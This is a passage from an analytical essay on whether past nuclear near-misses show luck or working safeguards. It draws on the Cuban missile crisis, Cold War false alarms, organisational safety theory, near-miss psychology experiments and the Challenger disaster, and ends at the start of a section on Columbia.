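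Cuba also held roughly 100 short-range nuclear warheads, meant for use against an invasion, that Washington did not know about. Hatfield states that Pliyev had authority to use them if American troops landed. That is doubtful, since the Soviet defence ministry drafted such an authorisation in September but never signed it, and on 27 October Moscow told him not to use nuclear weapons without its approval. But he or his officers might not have obeyed if American marines had landed, especially since some of the officers had just fired on a plane without his permission.

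All three were uncontrolled, at least by the two leaders, but they were not equally fragile. The U-2 over Chukotka came home safely, but if Soviet fighters had shot it down, Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond, as he did when one was shot down over Cuba. An invasion would have tested whether the short-range warheads would be used, but only Kennedy could order one, and he was looking for ways to avoid it. The danger in each case depended on a further decision by a leader who did not want war. The combination is harder to dismiss, because a second lost plane on the same afternoon, or a first American bombing raid, would have left Kennedy less room to hold back, and there was no plan for that.

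In their chapter *Facing Nuclear War*, Lebow and Pelopidas (2023) use counterfactuals of this kind to argue that the risks of unintended and runaway escalation were higher than people generally assume. The method is well suited to showing that a crisis could have led to war, but less suited to showing how likely that was. This is partly because a historian looking for small changes that would have made the crisis more dangerous will find them more readily than small changes that would have ended it sooner.

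Hatfield points out that before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States had suspended U-2 flights over the relevant areas for six weeks for political reasons. It therefore discovered the missiles late, which made every later decision more urgent. He counts this as bad luck, along with Pliyev's absence from his post. He contrasts these with Kennedy's convictions, which the president had sharpened by reading Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how Europe blundered into the First World War. The week of secrecy also helped. Prologue Magazine, which the US National Archives publishes, calls it a great advantage that neither Khrushchev nor Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, knew about the discovery. Robert Kennedy thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

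Most incidents involve both bad luck and good luck. The pilot over Chukotka was unlucky to get lost before being lucky to get home. Counting the bad luck does not make the risk small, but leaving it out exaggerates how much the world depends on a steady supply of good luck, because part of the good luck only offset the earlier bad luck.

### The verdicts of Acheson and McNamara

Two participants are famous for saying that luck decided the crisis, and writers often quote them together as if they agreed.

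Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, attributed the peaceful outcome of the Cuban missile crisis to "plain dumb luck". He was writing in *Esquire* in February 1969, in answer to Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), which showed the president managing the crisis with great skill. Acheson had favoured bombing the missile sites, but President Kennedy overruled him and sent him to Paris to inform President de Gaulle of the blockade. Acheson thought the administration had been too soft. "We were too eager to make an agreement with the Russians," he said, in a remark that The New York Review of Books takes from a book by the journalist Elie Abel, and he would have tightened the thumbscrew every day. Given that complaint, he seems to have meant that a weak policy succeeded when it should have failed, because Khrushchev's retreat was improbable. His verdict gives little support to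 the idea that the world narrowly escaped an accidental war, and following his advice would have increased the risk of one.

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, meant something else by luck. He was one of the six advisers who wrote in Time in 1982 that the gravest risk had been that events would carry the conflict beyond the leaders' control. In retrospect, though, they were "inclined to think" that both leaders would have taken every possible step to prevent that. Kalanyos notes that McNamara argued against luck's part in the outcome until later in life. At a conference in Havana in January 1992, he learned about the short-range nuclear warheads and heard from Castro what Cuba had been ready to risk. In The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*, the organisers recall that both men held thumb and forefinger almost together to show how close war had come.

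Hatfield quotes McNamara as saying that "we lucked out, absolutely lucked out, on both sides". In Errol Morris's film *The Fog of War* (2003), McNamara says, "At the end we lucked out. It was luck that prevented nuclear war." He adds that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational. So he is claiming that sensible leaders lacked control and that the outcome was fragile, because they were making decisions without knowing what was in Cuba, and a different decision about invading could have killed millions. What he learned in Havana is good evidence that an invasion would have been far more dangerous than he had supposed, but much weaker evidence that Kennedy was about to order one.

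Sherwin (2020), in *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, credits the leaders' wish to avoid war, Stevenson's advice, Kennedy's refusal to attack and Castro's success in frightening Khrushchev, but says that despite all this the crisis ended peacefully because of luck. These explanations are compatible because an outcome can require both good decisions and good luck, just as a safe landing in fog requires both a competent pilot and an empty runway. Historians have moved toward his view, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* observes that recent overviews treat the crisis less as an American victory than as a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe.

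### Overconfidence

Whether luck helped prevent a catastrophe matters for policy because overlooking its role can make people overconfident. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons itself creates danger. When a crisis ends well, observers credit good management and infer that it will see them through the next one. They then have less reason to avoid crises or to change the arrangements that made the last one so dangerous. In his view, the death of the last elite witness of the Cuban missile crisis and the Trump administration, then in its first year, made this danger more salient.

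His evidence comes largely from France, where he finds that some sources of this overconfidence are especially strong. He draws on primary documents that nobody had used before to trace how the French experienced the missile crisis and how their interpretation of it changed, and he compares France with other countries. Deterrence theory commonly assumes that the presence of nuclear weapons frightens leaders and that fear makes them careful. Pelopidas's results lead him to dispute that this happens automatically. If he is right, not every nuclear-armed leader will be as cautious in a crisis as Kennedy and Khrushchev were.

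Calm in Paris, however, is weak evidence of how calm a French president would be with his own bombers in the air. France was an ally that heard of the blockade after Kennedy had decided on it, and it had no forces in the confrontation. The French case does support the claim that a nuclear-armed state can form confident beliefs about controlling crises without having had to control one.

Other evidence suggests that success bred confidence. The CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War documents, remarks that the lessons American policymakers drew from the Cuban missile crisis rarely included humility or contingency, and that they applied those lessons to causes as different as the gradual escalation in Vietnam and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States Institute of Peace recounts the historian Eliot Cohen's argument that hubris from the crisis helped lead the aides of Kennedy and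 Lyndon Johnson into later disasters. But these were conventional wars, and the crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more careful with nuclear weapons. Within a year they had a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Overconfidence is a greater worry in leaders who have no memory of such a crisis and few people to contradict them. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, lists it among the biases that leaders of newer nuclear powers can act on freely, because many of them head personalist regimes that place few constraints on them.

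### Whether good judgement is luck

Much of what writers call nuclear luck is people making good decisions. Unal (2022), in a Chatham House paper on nuclear decision-making, notes that human judgement has frequently averted near-misses. Defenders of the safety reading consider Petrov's scepticism and Arkhipov's calm no more lucky than a fire door closing in a fire.

An officer's good judgement is a safeguard like a fire door only if the military deliberately selected for it. Airlines test pilots with simulated engine failures and do not let those who fail carry passengers, so when a pilot lands safely without engines, the passengers owe their lives to the airline's methods as well as to him. A military that picks duty officers for obedience and speed, and then survives because one of them was unusually doubtful, cannot credit its methods in the same way. Nor can it do so if the officer had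 to depart from procedure. If a colleague who followed the rules would have passed on the alarm as real, the rules were part of the danger.

This reply is good, but it shows only that nobody controlled the officer's hesitation, not that the hesitation was improbable. A disposition that nobody selected for may still be nearly universal. Perhaps almost anyone would hesitate before helping to start a nuclear war, whatever their instructions. If so, the officer's hesitation was reliable even though nobody arranged it. A departure from procedure is also weak evidence of luck by itself, because some procedures allow or require discretion, as Petrov's did.

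So the question is again how many others in the same post would have made the same decision. If 99 in 100 would have, the judgement works as a safeguard with a failure rate of 1 per cent, whether or not anyone designed it. If only one in two would have, there was a 50 per cent chance that whoever was on duty would decide differently. "Safeguard" and "luck" name the two ends of this scale, and much of the disagreement over which word to use would go away if people said roughly where on the scale they placed a given case.

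Several kinds of evidence would help to show how far an officer's good judgement was a matter of luck. The best would be unannounced drills in which many officers faced the same convincing alarm without knowing that it was a test. Selection and training records would show whether officers were chosen for scepticism or punished for it. The organisation's later actions are also evidence, since an organisation that values a judgement will usually write it into the rules and promote the person who made it. A fair count of good judgements also has to include the cases in which judgement failed but a later check worked. In the missile crisis, for example, Pliyev's subordinates made a decision that was wrong by Moscow's own standards, and the defence minister responded with a mild message that they had been too hasty.

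There is some evidence of how others might have acted in Kennedy's place, because the people around him said what they would have done. The Joint Chiefs wanted to attack, Acheson wanted to bomb, and others changed their minds during the week. Advisers can be bolder than the person who gives the order, so some of them might have held back if they had been president. Still, the United States Institute of Peace is right that the outcome could have been very different under another president. American voters had not chosen Kennedy for his restraint in a nuclear crisis, and his own government's agreed plan was to bomb the battery that shot down the U-2. It is more reasonable to call his judgement luck than that of most duty officers, because they had superiors who could catch a mistake.

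If the risk is low enough, however, avoiding a catastrophe does not require luck. If each incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing nuclear war, the chance of surviving all 59 near-misses on the longest list would be about 94 per cent. Odd coincidences that historians later find do not change that figure, so they cannot show on their own that luck prevented a war. The best candidate for a day when the remaining safeguards really were weak is 27 October 1962, because avoiding war depended mostly on the leaders' caution and they did not know the full extent of the danger.

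## The argument that safeguards and caution prevented nuclear war

Even if little more than two leaders' caution kept the Cuban missile crisis from becoming a war, the view that near-misses show safety could still be right about nearly every other incident. Its defenders have to show that the people in charge usually acted cautiously, and that safeguards caught most mistakes before the outcome depended on anyone's caution.

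### Tertrais's survey of alleged near-misses

Bruno Tertrais, deputy director of the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique, a French research institute, has made the best-known case for the first claim. In *On the brink*, Tertrais (2017) examines 37 episodes that people cite as close calls with nuclear catastrophe, of which 12 were technical incidents and the rest alleged crises. He rates them from "not-so-close" to "very distant", so in his view none deserves its reputation. He finds that, with rare exceptions, those in charge of nuclear weapons were responsible, prudent and careful, and he rejects luck as the explanation.

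His choice of cases is fair to his opponents because he starts with incidents they consider alarming. But the grades are one expert's ranking and do not show how likely each incident was to escalate. "Not-so-close" could mean a chance of 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000. Suppose that 34 of the 37 episodes carried no risk and the other three each carried a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. Even with nearly everyone behaving well, the chance of at least one nuclear war would have been about 14 per cent.

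Weiner (2023) objects that accounts of nuclear accidents routinely suggest that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that when something goes wrong, cooler heads prevail and the technical safeguards work. Each problem then looks like an exception that a country must tolerate for the sake of security. Simon Beard, who studies human extinction at Cambridge, partly agrees. In an article summarised by the university's research centre CRASSH, he calls near-misses a systemic feature of nuclear weapons, but he also finds that "cool heads tend to prevail" in both false alarms and deliberate provocations. If he is right, there should be a general reason for this.

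### Why leaders would hold back

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz offered one explanation for leaders' caution in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), subtitled *More May Be Better*. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous*, summarises the argument, which Waltz shared with several other theorists: very few political goals are worth a nuclear war, so states may press their claims but will back off far short of one. Leaders have often started conventional wars because they expected to win with few losses. Nobody can expect that against an enemy whose surviving weapons could destroy several cities. Waltz went further than most, arguing that even a nuclear-armed Iran would make the Middle East more stable. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, adds that leaders now regard nuclear use as off-limits, and that breaking this taboo would have consequences beyond the destruction itself.

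Waltz's argument is weaker once leaders believe a false alarm, but a leader who sees an alarm is seldom certain it is real. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the strategist Thomas Schelling argues that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." He concludes that deterrence can also work against accidental war, and that governments should constrain decisions as well as prevent accidents.

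A small calculation shows how strong this could be. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the extra harm from waiting if it is real, and *W* the harm from starting a war if it is false. Waiting is the better choice as long as

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *W*.

A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after an attack, so it loses fairly little by waiting to see whether a warning is real. If firing on a false alarm would be 20 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, firing makes sense only when the leader is more than 95 per cent sure that the attack is real. If a country keeps all its missiles in silos that a first strike would destroy, firing on a false alarm might be only twice as bad as waiting, and 67 per cent certainty would be enough. This is the most persuasive form of the safety argument because even unwise leaders have reason to wait if they have doubts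 and some weapons that would survive.

The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond. In the 1980s it therefore developed Perimeter, a system that could launch a semi-automatic retaliation if contact with the leaders was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding. Perimeter gave the leaders a reason to wait when a warning was doubtful. It also put the launch orders in the hands of a few officers in a bunker, which worried Bruce Blair.

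The historian Francis Gavin supports the safety reading mainly by listing predictions that failed. By 1947 many people thought a third world war with nuclear weapons was almost inevitable. Later experts expected dozens of states to build the bomb, and some thought a terrorist nuclear explosion on American soil was nearly certain. Mao's China had fought American troops in Korea, attacked India and talked of prevailing in a nuclear war. This made it a worse prospect than Iraq or Iran ever was, but it built few weapons and remained deterred. These failed predictions are strong evidence against the view that war was almost certain, but very little evidence against an estimate that the annual risk is 1 per cent.

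Gavin writes that the absence of war may have had little to do with nuclear weapons, that the crises over Berlin and Cuba would have been unlikely without them, and that nobody really knows why there has been no thermonuclear war. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reviews a book of his alongside three others that challenge Waltz's school. All start from the puzzle that nuclear-armed states, especially the United States, go on competing much as before. Gavin's archival work gives mixed support to the argument that leaders' caution can be relied on. He finds that officials almost always carry out the president's decisions on war and peace. But the American war plan remained a rigid, massive strike for years after the Kennedy administration had announced a more flexible strategy, so a president who wanted a limited response might have found that nobody had prepared one. James Schlesinger, Nixon's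 defense secretary, was stunned to discover how rigid the plan still was.

### Four false alarms

In the best-documented American false alarms, no president had to decide anything, because officers found the mistake first.

On 5 October 1960, the new missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet attack, with a certainty of 99.9 per cent according to Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015). The radar had detected the Moon rising over Norway. It had reached initial operational status only four days earlier, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the air force's official account. The design included a second kind of radar to track individual objects and so reduce false alarms, but the air force had left it out of the first phase to save money, and builders finished it the following July. Time's *Television Actuals* reports that the mistake came to light because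 the computers could not find a launch point or predict an impact point for any of the objects. The NORAD commander then decided that there was no attack. In a popular retelling, Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, an officer also asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was at the United Nations in New York.

A 1973 book quoted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Alice in Wonderland* says the alarm lasted 20 minutes. The book gets the radar's name wrong, so the figure deserves little trust. If it is right, the check took longer than the 15-minute minimum warning the radar was meant to provide.

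The alarm of 9 November 1979 lasted six minutes, until officers found that neither the radars nor the satellites had detected any missiles. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. NORAD test software that simulated an attack had somehow passed into the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the failure. The familiar story that a technician loaded the wrong tape came from Pentagon briefings, and the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls it a distortion.

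NORAD officers later told a senator that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. But according to the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was told by telephone at three in the morning that 250 missiles were coming, and then that there were 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and he was a minute away from telephoning President Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Gates tells the story second hand, so the timing may be off. If his account is roughly right, NORAD's doubts had not reached Brzezinski. The account also weakens the argument from doubt, because Brzezinski was convinced of the need to retaliate even though the United States had submarines at sea and every reason to wait.

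On 3 June 1980, a failing 46-cent chip put the digit 2 into messages that normally reported zero missiles, and headquarters received reports of 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the warning sensors showed nothing unusual, and officers at NORAD could see that their own displays were normal. They concluded that the warning was false before the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, though it still flew for hours. When the same error recurred three days later, the staff dealt with it without calling a threat assessment conference, according to a White House memo written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

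The alarm over the Norwegian rocket launched on 25 January 1995 went furthest up the chain of command. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. In the usual account, they took about eight minutes to establish that it was heading away from Russia. By then President Yeltsin, who had ten minutes to respond, had his nuclear briefcase open. One contributor to Future of Life Institute's *Nuclear Close Calls* thinks this was perhaps the most frightening incident of all, partly because even a single rocket on that flight path could plausibly have been the opening move of an attack, a nuclear explosion at high altitude to knock out electronics.

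In 1979 and 1980 the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so a call to the people at the sensors was enough to check the warning. In 1960 and 1995 the radar had detected a real object, and somebody had to work out what it was, which takes longer. There is least time to do this when the suspected missile comes from a nearby submarine. National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* records that on 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook an object in space for such a missile. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, telling Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Odom was probably describing this alarm.

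### Independent sensors and shared causes

A second type of sensor adds a lot of protection because it detects something different. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, while radars detect an echo from the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds can fool a satellite and the Moon can fool a radar, but neither is likely to fool both.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of two systems shows a false attack five times a year, for ten minutes each time. A year has 52,560 periods of ten minutes, so the chance that a given system is showing a false attack in any one of them is 5 in 52,560. If the two are independent, the expected number of periods a year in which both show one is

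52,560 × (5 ÷ 52,560)² ≈ 0.0005,

or about once in 2,100 years. Each system alone would raise a false alarm every ten weeks or so.

Now suppose that one in 100 of these false alarms has a cause that affects both systems, such as a fault in a computer that handles data from both. Both will then show a false attack once every 20 years. The protection is about a hundred times weaker, although 99 of every 100 false alarms are still independent. A third sensor would not help if its data passed through the same computer.

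A second sensor can also make false alarms more common, depending on how commanders use it. If they want never to miss an attack, they will act when either system reports one, and the two systems together will then produce about ten false alarms a year. The false-alarm probabilities multiply only if commanders wait for both systems to agree, but then they will miss any attack that one system fails to detect. By late 1961, the radar site at Thule had two separate communication routes to Colorado. The second route made a real warning less likely to get lost, but a false warning would have arrived twice.

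In November 1979 the same simulated attack appeared on screens at NORAD, the bomber headquarters and the Pentagon's command centre. To officers at each site, the other screens seemed to confirm their own, but all three had the same source. Someone caught the false alarm by checking the sensors directly.

A crisis can cause several safeguards to fail at once. Scott Sagan describes a false alarm on 28 October 1962 at a New Jersey radar that the military had hurriedly turned towards Cuba. Its operators reported that a missile was about to land near Tampa, Florida. A test tape had been simulating such a launch just as a satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that should have checked the report were not working, and NORAD could be sure it was false only when there was no explosion at Tampa.

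People's scepticism about warnings can also fail at every level at once. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the doubts in November 1979 to low tension. "Low" overstates the calm, since relations had worsened over the previous year, but nobody was expecting an attack that night. In a severe crisis, the duty officer, his general and the president would all be more ready to believe a warning, so multiplying their separate chances of error would badly underestimate the risk.

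### High reliability and normal accidents

Social scientists have long disputed whether organisations can keep such systems safe for decades. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company that ran a nuclear plant. These were high-reliability organisations, which ran hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to let whoever sees a problem act on it. On a carrier, a junior sailor who notices something wrong on deck can stop a landing.

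The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the Three Mile Island reactor accident, was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems have so many hidden connections that nobody can foresee how small faults will combine, and are so tightly linked that the faults spread before anyone can stop them. He called these failures normal accidents because they arise from how the system is built, so better staff can make them rarer but cannot rule them out.

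If La Porte and his colleagues are right, an archive of incidents should show faults that people caught early and reported honestly, and fewer failures where there were more checks. If Perrow is right, it should show combinations of faults that no planner had anticipated, and remedies that caused new problems by making the system more complicated.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested high reliability theory and Perrow's normal accident theory against the history of American nuclear weapons. He considered this a hard case for Perrow's theory because the safety record looked so good from outside. But he found a long series of hidden near-misses and concluded that Perrow's theory was the better guide.

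His most troubling finding is that safeguards can cause failures. In October 1962 a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong bell sounded, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving out and flashing his headlights. The bomber that crashed near Thule in 1968 was also there as a safeguard, and its crash could have caused the false alarm it was meant to prevent. Its crew was watching the radar station so that, if the station went silent, somebody could tell whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a cable had failed.

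The warning alarms fit this pattern. The false attack warning of 1979 came from a program for testing the warning computers. According to a Senate report, the chip failure recurred on 6 June 1980 because NORAD was running its computers to find the original fault. However, Harold Brown, the defense secretary, later told Carter that the suspected circuit would not fail again under test.

Leaders also did not always put safety first. Before November 1979, NORAD staff had seen the danger of testing on the live computer and asked for a separate one, but they did not get it because funds were lacking. A general later gave an assurance that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition, but the false alarms of 1980 followed within three months. Sagan complains that defence officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual rather than admit that they had designed parts of the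 system badly.

The archive supports Perrow and Sagan on what caused the alarms. No planner would have listed a bear, a moonrise and a test program as possible causes. How the alarms ended gives more support to La Porte and his colleagues. Officers at NORAD were sceptical of the computer in 1979, and in June 1980 they contained the second chip alarm at a lower level than the first. The safety reading depends much more on this part of high-reliability theory than on a low number of faults.

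Perrow's theory also has a weakness that archival research cannot fix. It gives no date by which a catastrophe should have happened, so 81 years without a nuclear war do not count against it. The high-reliability theory is harder to apply to nuclear command than to aircraft carriers. A carrier crew lands aircraft every day and soon learns which habits are dangerous, but no officer has ever handled a real nuclear attack. Good performance in drills and false alarms is encouraging, but few of the alarms were convincing, and almost none of those came during a crisis.

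Policy partly determines how tightly linked the nuclear system is. A government that can wait for the first explosions before responding has time to discover almost any false alarm, which makes Perrow's argument much weaker. Launch on warning removes that time. Blair thought that adding an option to launch under attack to the war plan in the late 1970s weakened the American safeguards, because officers had previously needed confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Odom argued against the option from inside the White House in 1979. He wrote in a memo published by the National Security Archive that the warning systems were "just not good enough to let us know that our ICBMs are ..."

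### Whether accidental war has become less likely

Even if Sagan's account of the Cold War is right, the danger may have fallen since. The world had more than 60,000 warheads in the 1980s and has about a fifth as many now. Bombers no longer patrol with hydrogen bombs aboard. Sensors and computers are better, and the standard lists contain no false alarm since 1995 that reached a head of state. The most useful evidence comes from Blair, who wrote that American warning failures continued after 1980 but did not trigger alert measures. One would expect this pattern if the faults continued and the checks improved.

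The scarcity of reported near-misses since 1995 may be partly due to secrecy, as may the apparent fall in weapons accidents. Even the older American record is uncertain. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023), Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a history of nuclear accidents, maintains that the Pentagon's official list of 32 accidents contains errors and omits key events.

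The total number of warheads is also a poor measure of this danger, since a false alarm can lead to war only through weapons that are ready to fire. NTI estimated that about 1,800 American and Russian weapons were ready for immediate launch when the world total was nearly 15,000. SIPRI's count of warheads on high alert in January 2026 is somewhat higher. The two counts may define readiness differently, but they don't suggest a decline.

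Better sensors reduce the errors that engineers know about, but not necessarily those that arise from connecting more sensors, computers and command posts. NORAD began to network its warning systems in 1972, and that network produced the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A larger network can compare more sources, but it also has more places where a single fault can corrupt them all. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger today because the details are secret.

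Nearly all the evidence about false alarms comes from two countries. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation* notes that the other nuclear powers mattered little during the Cold War. Political conditions rarely allowed China to threaten others with its weapons, Britain and France never came close to using theirs independently, and India and Israel kept theirs in the background.

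The US Defense Department has reported for several years that China is building the satellites, radars and procedures for launch on warning. If China finishes, three large nuclear powers, instead of two, will be able to launch missiles in response to an alarm alone. If the Chinese system is as prone to false alarms as the American and Russian ones, and China's leaders are as likely to believe them, the risk of a false alarm starting a nuclear war would rise by half. It could rise by more in the early years, while operators are still learning what can trigger a false alarm, as the Americans did at Thule. It would rise by less if China's leaders trusted their submarines and mobile missiles to survive a first strike, because they could wait and still be able to retaliate.

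## Whether organisations learn from near-misses

The evidence that organisations learn from near-misses is mixed. People who see past near-misses as a sign of safety often argue that each one should make the next less dangerous, because operators find out what triggers a false alarm and engineers find out which switch fails. Airlines and nuclear power plants have learned a lot from near-misses, but NASA lost two space shuttles to faults it had seen on many earlier flights.

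### Experiments on near-misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a manager who had skipped some checks under time pressure on an unmanned space mission. The manager's decisions were always the same, but each participant read one of three outcomes: the mission succeeded, it failed, or a fault appeared that would have ruined it if the spacecraft had not happened to be well placed relative to the Sun. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both quite differently from the one whose mission failed.

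In a second set of experiments, participants operating a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on and risk damaging its wheels in a dust storm, or wait. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but withheld a paragraph about earlier near-misses from the comparison group. Those who read it chose to drive on more often. Dillon and Tinsley found that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choice might have been reasonable if they had concluded that the wheels were sturdier than the data suggested. If this finding is right, asking managers for a probability will not reveal their complacency, because their estimate may stay the same while they take more risks.

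People can also remember the same near-miss in different ways. A family whose street floods up to the doorstep may conclude that the house stays dry in a storm, or that a few more centimetres of water would have ruined it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) tested the effect of this difference on decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and running a deep-water oil rig as a storm approached. People took more risks and fewer precautions when they saw the near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held across very different levels of real expertise. In Crisis Response Journal, Dillon calls the first kind "resilient" near-misses and the second "vulnerable" ones, and notes that almost any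 near-miss allows both interpretations.

Tinsley and colleagues restrict the term "near-miss" to "chance-dependent good outcomes" and explicitly exclude last-minute heroic efforts to avert a crisis. This distinction is close to the one between the luck and safety readings, but their experiments do not show that the luck reading is correct. Feeling safer after a chance escape is a mistake, because only luck prevented the harm. It is not obviously a mistake when a safeguard prevented the harm, as when officers at NORAD checked the sensors in 1979. The experiments do show that people can become more confident after good luck alone, so the confidence of a military that has come through many false alarms is poor evidence that its safeguards work.

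Later studies by the same researchers found similar effects. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) asked people whether they would buy flood insurance for a new home. The participants were about 100 MBA students and people interested in risk, according to ASIS International's *Prior Near Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011). One group heard nothing about past storms, another heard of a near-miss the year before, and a third of near-misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew of near-misses were less likely to buy insurance. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) traced part of the effect to optimism. Participants who learned of a harmless near-miss felt more optimistic in general, but their appetite for risk had not changed.

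Most of these participants were responding to imaginary situations, and the studies come largely from one group. People who face real storms may behave differently. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) studied South Carolina coastal residents who had received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in 1996, both of which came ashore elsewhere. They found little sign that the first false alarm made people ignore the second order. The near-miss effect is plausible and has appeared in several settings, but nobody knows how large it is among people with years of practice whose own lives depend on the decision.

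### Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never burn them. Engineers first found a burned O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. They calculated how much rubber a joint could lose before it leaked, noted that there was a backup ring, and judged the damage acceptable. By 1985 they were finding damage on most flights. That July, managers formally barred launches until the problem was resolved, then waived the bar for every launch that followed.

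The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and the company's own managers overruled the engineers. The charts they argued over showed only flights with damaged rings, and because one of those flights had been warm, temperature seemed to matter little. Nobody had compared these near-misses with the flights that had no damage. The comparison would have shown that rings were damaged on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only three of about 20 warmer ones.

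The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the records of these decisions, found that engineers and managers had followed the rules, contrary to the usual story that managers broke them to keep to a schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she showed that each formal review had accepted slightly more damage than the last. She called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from what the design requires because nothing bad has followed from it so far. According to AHRQ PSNet, an American website on patient safety, Vaughan also blamed the scattering of knowledge among groups that tended to keep it to themselves. Jones (2019), in *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, adds that the success of the Moon landings seems to have made NASA overconfident and careless before the shuttle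 flew.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote an appendix to its 1986 report about how NASA estimated risk. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers. At 1 in 100,000, he wrote, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer at the launch site had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought special care might bring this below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach.

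Feynman was particularly scathing about the "safety factor of three" that NASA officials claimed for the O-rings because one had burned only a third of the way through. He wrote that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was built to carry, even if the bridge does not collapse. The rings were not supposed to burn, so "erosion was a clue that something was wrong". He also compared relying on earlier successful flights to playing Russian roulette.

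A calculation with invented figures shows why he was right about the inference. Suppose an engineer at first thinks the joint is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound joint burns a ring on one flight in 50 and never fails, while a flawed one burns a ring on every second flight, and one in ten of those burns destroys the shuttle. Finding a burned ring raises the probability that the joint is flawed from 50 per cent to about 96 per cent. The shuttle's safe return, which NASA treated as the important news, then lowers it by only about half a percentage point.

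Vaughan and Feynman disagree about who made this mistake. Feynman contrasts sensible engineers with managers who fooled themselves. Vaughan's account of how the decision came about is more convincing, because engineers had also approved the burned rings in one review after another. But Feynman was right about the size of the risk. Two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in disaster, or 1 in 68. If the managers' figure had been correct, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

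### Columbia

NASA redesigned the joint after Challenger, and the joint never caused another accident. In that narrow sense, the agency learned from the disaster what it had not learned from the near-misses. But on 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the left wing.

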